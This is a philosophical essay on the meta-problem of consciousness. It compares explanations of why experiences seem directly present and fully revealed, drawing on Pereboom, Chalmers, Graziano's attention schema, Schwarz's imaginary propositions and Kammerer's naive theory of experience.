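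This work weakens Pereboom's premise less than it might seem to. He said that independent checks were very limited, not impossible, and few people have taken such a test. Mckilliam's method also starts by treating introspective reports as a fallible but generally useful guide to what people experience. It could show that someone has less imagery than she thinks, but not that introspection is wrong about every experience, because the physical measures count as evidence about experience only if introspective reports are mostly right. So Pereboom can still say that we have no independent way to measure the error he has in mind. Kammerer's detectors, however, suggest that this lack doesn't explain why the error is so hard to conceive.

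### Chalmers's robot and its simple relation to redness

The second group of explanations treats the misleading impression as part of how the brain represents itself. On one version, introspection labels mental states with simple qualities, much as vision labels surfaces with colours, and for similar reasons. Chalmers credits this idea to Pereboom and others and finds it promising. But he also raises the difficulty that if an experience of green seems to be just awareness of greenness, as he and many other philosophers think, it is unclear why introspection would need a second set of qualities.

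Chalmers therefore considers the possibility that the brain simplifies the relation between a person and what she perceives. He imagines a robot looking at a red square. Light from the square reaches the robot's camera and sets off a long series of internal processes that let it recognise the square, attend to it and act on it. Seeing the square consists in this complicated causal relation. The robot's visual system represents the square in simple terms, as a shape with a certain colour.

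The robot also needs to represent its own states, for instance to report which objects it has seen. It may have no access to most of the processes involved in seeing, and it has little use for the details. Its model of itself can therefore record only that it stands in a relation called "seeing" to the red square, without specifying what that relation consists in. Sometimes the robot will represent a red square without being sure that one is there, so its model also needs a relation that can hold even if there is no square. Chalmers calls this relation "awareness" or "visual experience".

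The robot now represents itself as standing in a simple relation, awareness, to something with a simple quality, redness. It actually stands in a complicated relation to a surface with complicated physical properties. If engineers gave the robot a complete diagram of its circuits, it would find nothing that looked like either the relation or the quality. Chalmers thinks a similar model in human brains might help explain why experiencing a red object seems so simple.

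The robot's model might also partly explain the sense of presentation. A robot that represents awareness as a relation without parts represents no intermediate steps, so it will represent itself as being in direct touch with redness. But direct contact does not make a relation seem undeniable. *The meta-problem of consciousness and the evidential approach* gives the example of a white object touching a red one. Kammerer represents the colours as simple qualities and the contact as a simple relation, yet he can easily suppose that he is hallucinating the whole scene, whereas he can't in the same way suppose that he only seems to be having the experience. So something other than simplicity must distinguish the relation of awareness from the relation of touching.

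### The attention schema and the evidence for it

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has developed the best-known scientific theory of this kind, the attention schema theory. The brain constantly selects some signals for deeper processing, and Graziano argues that it controls this process, attention, better if it has a model of it. The brain already has a rough model of how the limbs are arranged, which helps it to control movement. The attention schema would likewise leave out nearly all the detail. According to Kammerer's summary, it represents attention as a simple relation of awareness between a person and a piece of information, and this relation as a kind of "fluidic substance", an experience or a sentience. Nothing in the brain matches this description. Graziano has written that "Consciousness doesn't happen. It's a mistaken construct", although Chalmers notes that Graziano resists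 the label "illusionist".

Chalmers doubts that the brain is modelling attention. We ordinarily take ourselves to be aware of everything we perceive, including what we are not attending to, which is why the idea of unconscious perception seems odd at first. He thinks the brain is more likely to be modelling perception, or mental representation in general. He also complains that Graziano says little about why the model would represent awareness as ethereal. A simplified model of attention might just as well represent it as a sort of beam or grip, which would not seem puzzling.

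Graziano's laboratory has tested whether awareness helps people control their attention. In 2016 Taylor Webb, Hope Kean and Graziano showed people a visual cue, which they masked in some conditions so that people were unaware of it. The cue drew attention either way, but without awareness, attention was less stable over time and depended more on how strongly the cue stood out from its background. In later experiments by Andrew Wilterson and colleagues, the cue predicted where a target would appear. When people were aware of the cue, they learned to shift their attention towards the target's likely position without realising that the cue was informative. When they were unaware of the cue, it still attracted their attention, but they could not use it to find the target. In 2021 the group repeated these tasks in a brain scanner. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region above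 and behind the ear, accompanied the shift of attention only when people were aware of the cue.

Also in 2021, Wilterson and Graziano trained artificial neural networks to play a simple game of catch, in which they had to follow the ball with a movable spotlight of attention. Networks with an attention schema, here a simple representation of the spotlight's state, learned to play. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers disabled the schema after training, and networks that had never had one learned poorly. Kathryn Farrell, Kirsten Ziman and Graziano extended this work to social tasks in 2024, using the kind of attention mechanism found in large language models. Networks with a schema were better at judging what other networks were attending to, and their own attention was easier for other networks to judge. Pairs of networks with a schema also did better at painting a scene together,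 a task that required them to predict each other.

The neural networks support Graziano's claim that a model of attention is useful, but they provide no evidence about the sense of acquaintance. A record of where a spotlight is pointing does not represent the network as being in direct contact with anything, and the researchers did not train the networks to make judgments about their own awareness. The experiments with people show that awareness is associated with control of attention. Other theories predict this too, including theories that we become aware of information when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning and action. Participants did not have to judge whether their experiences seemed directly present or fully revealed. To test the theory as an account of acquaintance, researchers would have to find out whether disturbing a person's attention schema changes these judgments.

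To explain why people find his theory hard to believe, Graziano compares it with Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours. The visual system represents white as simple, so people believed that white light was pure and found Newton's claim implausible. Graziano thinks his own claim meets resistance for the same reason.

Kammerer replies that this explains only why people are reluctant to believe illusionism, not why they have trouble making sense of it. He is extremely confident that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he is an armless person having a dream. He has more trouble supposing that he only seems to be having an experience of his friend's red dress. Seeming to have the experience appears to be enough for having it, so the supposition starts to seem incoherent.

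A reviewer of Kammerer's article suggested that the difficulty might be temporary. Hilary Putnam pointed out that people may be unable to say how a statement could be false until someone develops a better theory. In the eighteenth century, for example, nobody could describe a physical space that did not obey Euclid's geometry. Kammerer answers that people could still entertain the general idea that Euclid might be wrong about reality. Kant held that Euclidean space belongs to the way things appear to us, and that we have no reason to think it belongs to things in themselves. With experience, people have trouble drawing this distinction between how things appear and how they are.

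Kammerer relies here on his own reactions and on those of other philosophers, such as John Searle, who wrote that "surely no sane person could deny the existence of feelings". Illusionists can evidently make sense of their own view. But if a fair number of people react as Kammerer does, a strong built-in belief is not enough to explain their reaction.

### Liu on the sense of revelation

So far the difficulties have mainly concerned the sense of presentation. Liu (2020), in *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation*, asks whether Pereboom's hypothesis can explain the sense of revelation. She divides revelation into the claim that having an experience puts us in a position to know that its felt quality is a certain way, and the claim that being that way is the quality's essence. A person who knows that a triangle is a closed three-sided figure knows the essence of triangles in this sense. Someone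 looking at a tomato may feel that she knows just as fully what her experience of red is like, although all she can say is "It is like *that*."

Explaining the sense of revelation without assuming it is accurate requires explaining why people are inclined to believe both claims. On Pereboom's hypothesis, introspection represents an experience as having a felt quality that it does not have. This could explain why people think they know what the quality is like. And since introspection represents the quality as having nothing more to it, people may conclude that they know its whole essence.

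Liu's reply depends on what it means for introspection to "represent" something. If it means only that people believe their experience has a felt quality, she finds the hypothesis implausible, because having such a quality seems quite different from believing that one has it. She also asks where the false belief would come from. It can't come from a misleading appearance, since on this reading there is only the belief. Carelessness also can't explain it, because no amount of attention would uncover the experience's physical nature. People can't just be expecting the quality, as the student expected pain, because they would first need a concept of it, and they usually get such concepts by having the experience.

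Pereboom prefers to say that introspective representations are experiences, so a second experience misrepresents the first as having a felt quality. But the second experience also seems to have a felt quality, so a third is needed to misrepresent the second. Pereboom denies that this goes on forever, because at some level a person merely believes that she is representing a mental state. Liu doubts that three experiences that all lack felt quality could create the illusion of it. If a false belief about the third experience is supposed to help create the illusion, that belief needs explaining too. She concludes that the best explanation of why revelation seems true is that it is true, unless illusionists can offer a better one.

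Her conclusion does not solve the meta-problem as Chalmers states it, because it explains people's judgments by appeal to the felt qualities themselves. Some of her objections also assume what illusionists deny. Illusionists think a state can misrepresent something as having a felt quality without having one itself, just as a sentence can describe a noise without being noisy. Her question about where the concept comes from is fair, but a defender of simple qualities could answer that evolution built representations of such qualities into introspection, as it built colour representations into vision.

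The second claim is harder for both Liu and Pereboom to explain. On both accounts, people take the felt quality to be the whole essence because they find nothing else when they introspect. But a representation can leave something out without representing it as absent. A child's drawing of a house includes no pipes, and nobody concludes that the house has none. Getting from "introspection shows me nothing more" to "there is nothing more" requires the same step as in Armstrong's stage trick. So a simplified model of experience does not by itself explain the sense of revelation, because it does not explain why people take the model to be complete.

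### Whether a mistake would survive reflection

Kammerer's main objection to Armstrong, Dennett and Pereboom is that they trace the sense of acquaintance to a faulty inference, but the sense persists on reflection. For example, a student who reads Armstrong may agree that failing to find nerve cells by introspection is no evidence that there are none. If her sense of acquaintance came from that inference, it should fade, at least while she keeps the point in mind, but Kammerer thinks it does not.

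The strength of this objection depends on the type of inference involved. People can redo arithmetic, but they can't control the automatic processes by which the brain works out a shape from its shading. Armstrong's own example is automatic, since a spectator who knows about the black cloth will presumably still see a headless woman. If the brain, on finding no gaps in what introspection shows, automatically represents it as complete, the impression could survive any amount of reflection. Such an account avoids Kammerer's objection, but it now attributes the impression to how the brain represents its access to experience, rather than to a mistake in people's reasoning. It therefore belongs with the theories of simplified self-description, and it must also explain why the brain represents its access as complete for experiences but not for background beliefs.

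In his 2019 reply to Kammerer, Pereboom acknowledges, as Liu notes, that his proposal "resists imaginative conception". This need not count against its truth. Physicists believe in a curved, four-dimensional spacetime that none of them can picture. Similarly, a person could accept on theoretical grounds that her experiences lack the nature they seem to have, while still being unable to imagine it. But Kammerer's objection was that Pereboom had not explained why the hypothesis is so hard to imagine, and a lack of independent checks does not seem to explain it.

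Kenneth Williford defends a descendant of Armstrong's view in *Headlessness without Illusions* (2020). His view is a form of weak illusionism, which accepts that experiences are real. He connects introspective opacity with the special concepts we use to think about our experiences, and argues that together they account for all four of Chalmers's classes of problem intuition. He hopes this will answer Chalmers's main arguments against two kinds of materialism. One accepts that we can never deduce facts about experience from physical facts, and the other holds that we can't do so yet. Williford says his account can "mollify" the intuitions behind the hard problem, which is a more modest aim than removing them. This aim fits the experience of physicalists who still feel the pull of dualism but no longer trust it. Williford also has much less resistance to explain, because he does not ask anyone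 to believe that experiences are unreal.

Graham Peebles argues in *Two Problems for Non-Inferentialist Views of the Meta-Problem* (2020) against Chalmers's view that judgments about the hard problem arise from introspection without inference. According to Peebles, people do not actually come to recognise the hard problem this way. He also finds it unclear how introspection alone could supply the ideas needed to state the problem, since a headache, for example, does not supply a concept of physical explanation. He thinks both points make sense if people infer that there is a hard problem.

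Peebles and Kammerer can both be right if they are talking about different stages. Introspection might give people a lasting impression that their experiences are directly present and fully revealed. They would then need to reason, and to know something about brains, to conclude that science can't explain these experiences. Someone could correct the reasoning and keep the impression, as many physicalists seem to do. On this account, Peebles has a good case about the hard problem but not about the sense of acquaintance, which need not involve any thought about physics or explanation.

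### How the two approaches meet the seven requirements

Both approaches can be topic-neutral, since they explain people's judgments in terms of missing information and simplified models, but it is doubtful whether Graziano's version is. If the attention schema represents attention as "an experience" or "a sentience", then his description of what the model represents uses the notion of consciousness, and he still has to explain in neutral terms what the model contains and why.

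The comparison with belief is a serious problem for explanations that attribute the sense of acquaintance to a mistaken conclusion. When people introspect a background belief, they find no nerve cells, no intermediate steps and no sign that anything is missing, yet they have no sense of acquaintance with it. Theories of simplified self-description offer more possible answers. Chalmers suggests that the brain can represent a belief as a relation to a complex content, such as that the cat is on the mat, without needing a new set of qualities. The functions of belief may also be easier to represent than those of awareness. Or perhaps acute puzzlement arises only when a simple relation is combined with a simple quality, as happens in perception but not in belief. But the answer he prefers appeals to the sense of acquaintance, which is what needs explaining here.

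Neither approach explains why people find it so much harder to deny their experiences than to deny that objects have colours as we see them. Simple qualities and relations occur in vision too, and people can deny those without much trouble. A lack of independent checks would at most make people slow to suspect a mistake.

Theories of simplified self-description explain well why evolution would produce a mind like this. Keeping a rough record of one's own states takes fewer resources than keeping a detailed one, and Graziano's neural networks show that even a very simple model can be useful. Explanations based on a mistake do not need the mistake to be useful, because it could be a side effect of introspection that supplies only the information we need. They also better explain why some people have no sense of acquaintance, since not everyone makes the same mistakes. If the sense is built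 into the way every human brain represents itself, people who say they lack it must either be overruling it or have unusual brains.

The two approaches are more convincing together than apart. A simplified model could explain why experience seems to involve simple qualities that we stand in a direct relation to. If the brain also fails to represent this model as a model, that could explain why the model's contents seem to be all there is, and why the impression survives reflection. But given good evidence, people can usually accept that something they took to be complete and accurate was neither. The combined account still doesn't explain why many people find it hard even to understand what such an error about their own experiences would be.

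## Explanations from certainty built into perception

Perhaps the brain has to treat its sensory states as certain in order to learn from them, and this is why people find it hard to understand how they could be wrong about their own experiences. Kammerer calls theories that start from this idea "designed certainty" views. If such a view is right, careful reasoning would not remove the certainty, because the certainty doesn't come from reasoning. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proposed the first such view while working on a problem about probability that has no obvious connection with consciousness.

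### The input problem

Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, starts by looking out of his window and seeing that it is raining. He would have the same experience if a film crew were spraying water onto the street, or if someone had replaced his window with a very good screen. So looking out should make him more confident that it is raining, but not absolutely certain.

Bayesian theories treat a person's confidence in a claim as a probability, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When someone learns a fact E, her new confidence in any hypothesis H should equal the confidence she previously had in H on the assumption that E is true:

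P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

Philosophers call this rule conditionalization. It gives E itself a probability of 1, so it applies to perception only if perception makes people certain of something. Schwarz's example suggests that this can't be a fact about the weather. Traditional empiricists said it was a fact about how things appear.

Richard Jeffrey wanted to do without such certainties, and in 1965 he proposed a more general rule. Suppose you glimpse a tablecloth in a dim room, and come away thinking that it is green with probability 0.6 and blue with probability 0.4. Jeffrey's rule adjusts the rest of your beliefs to match:

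P_new(H) = Σ P_old(H | E_i) · q_i

Here the E_i are the possibilities that the glimpse bears on directly (green and blue), the q_i are their new probabilities, and Σ means you add up the results. If you already thought that a green cloth in this house would be linen with probability 0.9, and a blue one with probability 0.2, your new probability that the cloth is linen should be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62.

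Jeffrey never explained where the weights q_i come from. Rudolf Carnap had pointed out this gap, now called the input problem, in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. The type of glimpse can't fix the weights alone, because people who know different things about the tablecloths in the house should draw different conclusions from the same glimpse. Adding your earlier opinion about the colour still isn't enough to fix them. Suppose a first glimpse raises your probability for green from 0.3 to 0.6. A second glimpse from the same spot should barely change it, but an equally unclear glimpse from a new angle should change it more. To treat these cases differently, you need some record of what the first glimpse was like, and your opinions about tablecloths may not include one.

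Without an answer, almost any reaction to an experience would be acceptable. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives the example of someone who looks at tea leaves and comes to believe that the stock market will soon collapse. If she had no reason to think that tea leaves predict the market, her new belief is irrational, but she could have followed Jeffrey's rule perfectly in reaching it.

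### Schwarz's imaginary propositions

Schwarz looks for a solution by asking how to build a robot that searches for mushrooms or tennis balls. The signal from its camera doesn't determine what is in front of the robot, since a white cube under red light can produce the same signal as a red cube under white light. But the designers can give the robot a probability for receiving each signal in each situation. To store these probabilities, the robot needs some way to represent the signals. Labels such as "A" and "B" are enough, so it needs no information about electrochemistry. When a signal arrives, the robot gives the matching label a probability of 1 and conditionalizes on it.

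Schwarz calls these labels "imaginary" propositions and claims about the world "real" ones, by analogy with imaginary and real numbers. An imaginary proposition serves to connect incoming signals with changes in the robot's beliefs about the world, but does not itself describe a way the world might be.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to the object in front of it being red. Let S be the imaginary proposition that goes with a particular signal from its colour sensor. The robot gives S a probability of 0.9 if the object is red and 0.05 if it is not. In a hundred such situations, it expects 20 red objects, 18 of which would set off the signal, and 80 objects of other colours, 4 of which would. When the signal arrives, the probability that the object is red therefore rises to 18/22, or about 0.82.

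The robot then learns that the lamp overhead is red, and that in this light the sensor would send the same signal with probability 0.9 whatever colour the object was. The signal is therefore no longer evidence about the object's colour, so the probability that the object is red falls back to 0.2. The probability of S stays at 1 throughout.

This solves the input problem. The weights in Jeffrey's rule are the probabilities of "red" and "not red" given S. They start at 0.82 and 0.18 and change with what the robot knows about lamps and sensors. A second identical signal makes little difference, because the robot already expects it after the first. Schwarz later described this as "updating without evidence", since the robot never has to become certain of anything about its surroundings.

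A brain could not follow this method exactly. Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, considers an eye with a million receptors, each of which can distinguish ten kinds of light. The number of different signals it could send is a one followed by a million zeros, which is more than any brain could list. He therefore suggests that the labels go with a compressed description, in terms of edges, shapes, movements and colours, that the visual system produces. This also fits better with what people experience, which can change while the signals from the eyes stay the same, as it does when each eye sees a different grid.

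Schwarz also suggests that the visual system settles quickly on a single guess about what is there, because someone who sees a rock flying at her head should duck before she identifies it. This could explain why two lines can still look unequal to a person who knows they are equal. She is certain of the imaginary proposition that goes with their looking unequal, but not that they are unequal.

### How such a system would come to believe in special facts

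AI engineers already use methods much like Schwarz's, and neuroscientists have found similar models useful for studying perception. Schwarz adds an account of how the world would seem to such a system. The robot can revise its beliefs about the object, the lamp and even the condition of its own sensor, but S keeps its probability of 1. The robot may also know of no set of physical facts that would make S certain. Even with a complete diagram of its circuits, it could still treat S as a further question. If it discovered that S always accompanies a certain event in those circuits, it would regard the two as reliably connected but distinct, which is what many dualists believe about pain and the brain.

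Schwarz thinks that if this robot could talk and started to theorise about perception, it would be no surprise for it to conclude that perception reveals special facts only loosely connected with physical ones. It might conclude this even in an entirely physical world. He doesn't think special words or concepts explain this, because even a creature without language could work in this way and be puzzled.

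He applies the idea to Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. She knows that red things cause a certain physical state in people's brains, but she doesn't know which imaginary proposition goes with that state in her own. When someone shows her a red chip without naming its colour, she becomes certain of an imaginary proposition, but still can't tell which physical state she is in. Even if someone had told her the day before which physical state she would be in, she would not have known which imaginary proposition to expect. So she seems to learn a fact that was missing from her physics.

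Schwarz also asks readers to imagine skiing, with icy wind in their faces and snow-covered slopes ahead. Someone reading indoors can apparently rule out being in that situation now. David Lewis thought that physicalists had to reject this impression. He argued that if experiences are brain states, anyone who could rule out other experiences merely by having one could also rule out other brain states, and "Making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!" Schwarz replies that the person reading rules out the skiing by its imaginary features. The imaginary proposition that goes with reading excludes the one that goes with skiing whatever the physical facts are, so the person learns nothing about neurons.

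Schwarz's proposal also explains an intuition that has received less attention. It seems conceivable that everyone's experiences run two hours late, so that people eating breakfast feel as if they were still asleep, but this seems much stranger than a world with different laws of physics. The case is conceivable because imaginary propositions are logically independent of physical ones. It seems absurd because a system must begin with strong expectations about which signals go with which situations for perception to be useful, and these expectations give such mismatches a very low probability.

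### Clark, Friston and Wilkinson's version

In *Bayesing Qualia* (2019), Andy Clark, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Sam Wilkinson adopt Schwarz's idea with some changes. They treat the brain as a hierarchy whose levels together work out the likely causes of sensory signals. According to *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, they take our representations of qualia to be encodings at a middle level of this hierarchy. A middle-level encoding might specify a round red shape but leave open whether it belongs to a tomato or a rubber ball. Clark and his colleagues think this helps explain why experience seems so concrete.

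On their view, the brain infers qualia rather than starting from them as data. As *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* describes their proposal, people come to believe in these puzzling states because the belief helps them predict how they and others will respond. For example, someone who thinks a drink tastes bitter to her friend can predict that he won't finish it.

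Clark and his colleagues also think that the brain's confidence in these encodings is very high but below 1. If one level reached complete certainty, it would fix its answer and block further processing across the other levels. The person nevertheless reports complete certainty, though Clark and his colleagues add that people can be somewhat sceptical about this certainty when they reflect.

*Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures in deep predictive processing systems* (2023) explains the puzzlement without relying on especially certain middle-level representations. On this account, a system uses a model of itself to conclude that it is having an experience, but does not recognise that it is using a model. It therefore takes the experience as given, as it does trees and cars. But people can easily suppose that a tree in front of them is a hallucination.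 If experiences are no more certain than trees, something else must explain why people can't as easily suppose that they only seem to be having an experience.

### Whether people are certain of their experiences

Kammerer first objects that people have no special certainty about their experiences. He means psychological certainty, which is complete confidence, justified or not. He argues that if people had this certainty about their experiences, they should never be able to revise their judgments about them, but people do revise them. The student who took an icicle for a razor soon accepts that he felt no pain. People who believe that they see colour right out to the edge of their visual field are fairly easy to persuade that they don't. Strong illusionists deny that they have any experiences.

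Schwarz answered in a January 2023 blog post, *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty*. He compares the student to someone who knows exactly what gnocchi are made of and how people eat them, but wrongly classifies them as pasta. The student may similarly put a sensation in the wrong category without being uncertain about the sensation itself. Other mistakes occur because extracting information from an experience takes work. For example, Schwarz has 14 pens on his desk and might think at a glance that there are 15, although his visual experience plausibly settles the number.

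Kammerer anticipated the distinction between having a sensation and classifying it, and he accepts that it can apply to the icicle. He is less convinced that peripheral colour involves merely a mistake of classification, or is like miscounting pens. But the comparison with the pens seems reasonable. Someone who looks straight ahead while a friend holds a playing card at the edge of her view can discover that she can't tell its colour, much as Schwarz can discover his mistake by counting. In both cases, a person can have an experience and describe it wrongly.

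Schwarz does not claim that people are certain of every detail of their experience. He thinks it is unclear whether someone can rule out feeling very slightly warmer than she does. A student also pointed out to him that when surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, one half may be unaware of an experience in the other. Such a patient might reasonably say, using the left half, that she doesn't know whether she is experiencing red in the right. Schwarz accepts that his model can't explain this uncertainty, and claims only that people work somewhat like the ideal robot.

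Illusionists are the most serious counterexample. Schwarz replies that they deny experiences as philosophers define them, whereas his model implies only that people become certain of something, which they need not think of as a "phenomenal experience". Kammerer answered in the comments on Schwarz's post that illusionists should be understood as denying consciousness as people identify it through examples, such as the taste of coffee or a toothache. On that reading, they are more likely to be denying what the imaginary propositions are about. Schwarz replied that these propositions have no implications about causes or functions, and that we have no mental words for them.

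This reply preserves the claim that people are certain, but makes it less useful for solving the meta-problem. If they are certain only of something for which they have no words, Schwarz still has to explain how this certainty leads them to judge that they are undeniably in pain. His 2019 article imagines a community whose members learn to say a particular sentence whenever they burn their fingers and a specific imaginary proposition comes to have a probability of 1. This explains how they could come to talk about pain, but not why they would find it absurd to suppose that pain doesn't exist.

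Clark, Friston and Wilkinson can explain the counterexamples more easily, because people sometimes give up beliefs they are only nearly certain of. But people are nearly certain of many things. Kammerer is nearly certain that his name is François, that he has two hands, that he is not the Queen of the United Kingdom and that the world has existed for more than ten seconds. None of these facts seems to him directly presented or fully revealed.

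Clark and his colleagues might answer that the near-certainty belongs only to the brain's processing and that the person is fully certain. But some people, the illusionists, express doubt. Kammerer also considers a version in which people are nearly certain of their experiences but fully certain that they are fully certain. Such people might say, "Perhaps I'm not experiencing red, but I believe it is impossible that I'm not." Nobody talks like this, and Kammerer is unsure whether Clark and his colleagues had this version in mind.

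Schwarz observes that sceptical stories almost always keep people's experiences the same and change everything else, which is the best evidence that certainty about experience is special. For example, the armless dreamer whom Kammerer imagines still has Kammerer's experiences. So there seems to be a difference between having experiences and having hands, even if Kammerer would bet equally heavily on both. It is less clear that the difference is one of confidence, since nobody can tell by introspection whether her confidence is 1 or 0.9999. Kammerer attributes the difference to an intuitive theory of what experiences give us evidence for, and he bases his own explanation of the sense of acquaintance on that theory.

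### Whether certainty would produce a sense of acquaintance

Kammerer's second objection is that even if people had this certainty, it would not explain the sense of acquaintance. He distinguishes psychological certainty from epistemic certainty, which a belief has if its justification is as strong as possible. A gambler who is sure that he will win the next hand has psychological certainty but not epistemic certainty. In *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts*, Barz says that several philosophers, including Gertler, Chalmers and Balog, hold that some judgments about our own experiences can't be false and that acquaintance explains why. Barz replies that if any such judgments exist, they are infallible because making them makes them true, as with "I am now making a judgment." This dispute is about how good our knowledge of experience is, and someone could settle it without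 finding out how confident anyone feels.

Kammerer argues that the sense of acquaintance is also an impression of how good our access to our experiences is, so it can't just be confidence. He thinks philosophers may have overlooked this because "certainty" can mean either the confidence or the impression. Confidence could still cause the impression, but he offers three kinds of case to show that it does not reliably do so.

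The first is arithmetic. People are certain that 1 + 1 = 2, but the number one doesn't seem to be present to them as a toothache does. Kammerer grants that this is not decisive. Russell thought that we are acquainted with universals as well as sense-data, and perhaps certainty produces the impression of acquaintance only when it concerns matters that we can't work out by pure thought.

Kammerer therefore imagines a person who wakes up completely convinced that there is intelligent life on Mars. She would bet her life on it. She has never been to Mars, no Martian has contacted her, and she can find no reason for her belief. She may wonder whether she had a revelation or whether someone erased her memory of meeting a Martian, but she regards these explanations as guesses. The actual cause might be a tiny stroke during the night. Kammerer thinks she need not have any impression of being in direct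 contact with the facts about Mars. If she came to believe that she had some special access to Mars, she would have reached that theory by reasoning, and she could give it up in the same way.

Delusions provide real examples of his third kind of case. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and people with Cotard delusion may believe that they are dead. Many hold these beliefs with great conviction while recognising how strange they are. One Capgras patient, asked how the story would sound coming from somebody else, answered, "I would find it extremely hard to believe." Another argued that her daughter was an impostor because the woman wore too much make-up and details about where she worked were inconsistent. A woman with Cotard delusion didn't know how she had died but suggested, "Maybe I died of the flu." None of the three claimed special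 access to these supposed facts.

Kammerer admits that this evidence is imperfect. The interviewers may not have asked the right questions, and some philosophers doubt that delusions are ordinary beliefs. The illness might also have damaged whatever normally turns certainty into a sense of acquaintance. But the cases put the burden on defenders of designed certainty to show how certainty leads to that sense.

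Schwarz agrees that certainty alone is not enough. He suggests that the sense of acquaintance comes from the way perception makes us certain. A stimulus makes the system certain of something new without any inference, so special facts will seem to be directly presented to it.

But the person who wakes up believing in Martians also becomes certain of something new without inferring it. Schwarz therefore needs a further difference, and there are two in his model. Mars is far away, so she can sensibly ask how the information reached her, whereas an imaginary proposition isn't about anything at a distance. Her conviction is also a single fixed belief, while imaginary propositions change whenever we move our eyes. A fairer test would be a person whose certainties concerned no particular place or physical object and changed whenever she turned her head. We can be much less confident that she would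 have no sense of acquaintance.

Another criticism, which Kammerer made in the comments, is that if the explanation is that information arrives directly and without inference, high confidence would do just as well as complete certainty. Schwarz answered that certainty still helps, because the sense of acquaintance includes the impression that its object is fully revealed. Kammerer asked how certainty would produce this impression, and pointed out that people with delusions do not seem to claim that they are infallible.

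Schwarz could answer that an imaginary proposition is a bare label, so once the robot is certain of it, there is nothing more to find out. But having no further questions about something is different from having the impression of knowing its whole nature. Someone who sees that a coin has landed heads up has no further questions about which side is showing, but she doesn't conclude that she knows the coin's whole nature. So certainty doesn't explain this impression, and neither do theories of simplified self-description.

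### Certainty and the seven requirements

Schwarz's explanation is topic-neutral, because he describes the robot only in terms of signals, labels and probabilities. It also explains better than its rivals why evolution would produce such a system. An animal that remembers leaving a snake-shaped stick in the grass, and later sees the same shape there, should conclude that the stick is still there. An animal without that memory should be more worried about a snake. Imaginary propositions let the same signal lead to different beliefs in the two cases. Because they are part of how perception normally works, we should expect their effects to survive reflection.

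The proposal also separates experiences from background beliefs. The belief that Paris is in France isn't a sensory input, so it has no accompanying imaginary proposition. This explanation fits colours, sounds and pains better than passing thoughts and moods, which don't obviously come from any sense organ. Schwarz writes that experience mainly accompanies perception "along with a few other things that happen in the brain", and he would have to explain why those other things have imaginary propositions too.

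The model also allows for people who find nothing puzzling about experience. Schwarz points out that a system's considered judgments need not match its basic model of the world, and that his proposal doesn't imply that everyone has the intuition. But if the same perceptual machinery can leave one person a dualist and another unpuzzled, something else must account for the difference.

The proposal does less well at explaining the two parts of the sense of acquaintance. It partly explains the sense of presentation, because sensory information arrives without any reasoning that the system could notice. It doesn't explain the sense of revelation, but it doesn't need that sense to explain why physical facts and imaginary propositions seem separate. A system that represents them as logically independent will find them separate even if it doesn't think it knows the whole nature of either.

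The proposal seems most promising as an explanation of why people can give up the belief that tomatoes are red more easily than the belief that they themselves experience red. Schwarz suggests that the brain reuses the features in its sensory labels to represent the colours of objects. On this view, the tomato's redness is a hypothesis about the world, and its probability can fall, as it did for the robot under the red lamp, while the label's probability stays at 1. None of the theories of simplified self-description includes such a difference.

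But this explains why people resist illusionism only if what they are certain of is what illusionists deny, and Schwarz replied to Kammerer that it isn't. He could say that most people are certain of something they wrongly think illusionists deny. The resistance should then fade once someone understands what illusionists mean, but Kammerer is an illusionist himself and still finds it hard to make sense of only seeming to have an experience. Schwarz therefore has to explain how there can be illusionists if the certainty covers what they deny, or find another explanation of why their view is so hard to believe if it doesn't.

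## Kammerer's explanation from how we conceive of evidence

François Kammerer thinks the sense of acquaintance comes from the content of introspection itself, not from faulty reasoning or certainty. When Anna looks at an apple, her visual system represents it as red. When she introspects, her brain represents her experiences as states that she knows in a special way. *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences* ends by sketching this idea. On this view, "acquaintance" is philosophers' name for a relation that people already represent whenever they introspect.

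Kammerer points out that presentation and revelation are both ideas about evidence. A pain is present to Anna when it is part of her evidence, and revealed to her when its whole nature is part of her evidence. He therefore asks how a mind would represent its own and other people's evidence, rather than how it would represent its internal states. He calls this the evidential approach, and counts Schwarz's theory as another example of it.

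### The naive theory of experience

*The illusion of conscious experience* (2019) gives Kammerer's most detailed account of what introspection represents. People understand one another with the help of a naive theory of mind, a set of capacities for explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and experiences. Many psychologists and philosophers think we use the same capacities to understand ourselves. Kammerer agrees, and adds that these capacities form a module, an innate and specialised system that works quickly and automatically, with little influence from a person's other beliefs. Anna has no conscious access to the module's principles, just as she has none to the rules her visual system uses to judge distance.

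Her concept of an experience of red has two parts, on this account. One is the concept of red that she applies to apples and postboxes. The other is a general concept of experience, which is the same for colours, noises and aches. The naive theory gives this general concept its meaning. Kammerer calls his account TCE theory, because it treats our concepts of experiences as "Theoretically determined Concepts of Epistemologically special states", meaning states with a special role in knowledge. He describes the core of the naive theory in four principles, which amount to this:

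1. Things can appear to a person, correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear because of internal states that the person undergoes and does not produce by judging or deciding. These states are experiences.
3. A state of this kind makes appear whatever it most resembles.
4. An experience of something is a state that makes that thing appear.

Kammerer's explanation depends mostly on the third principle. An experience of a green apple resembles a red apple somewhat, but an experience of a red apple resembles one more closely. In Kammerer's sense, a state "most resembles" a red apple if it resembles one and no other state the person could undergo resembles one more closely.

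Kammerer does not believe this principle himself. He thinks nothing in us makes things appear by resembling them, but according to the naive theory, something does. Naive physics contains similar errors, such as the idea that a moving object carries an internal force that keeps it going.

### From the apple to the pain

Suppose Anna seems to see a red apple on the table. According to the naive theory, she is in the state that, of all the states she could be in, most resembles there being a red apple in front of her. The apple is not one of her states, so she could be in the same state without any apple, for example in a dream. The naive theory therefore lets us distinguish how things appear from how they are, which Kammerer thinks is one of the main uses of our concept of experience.

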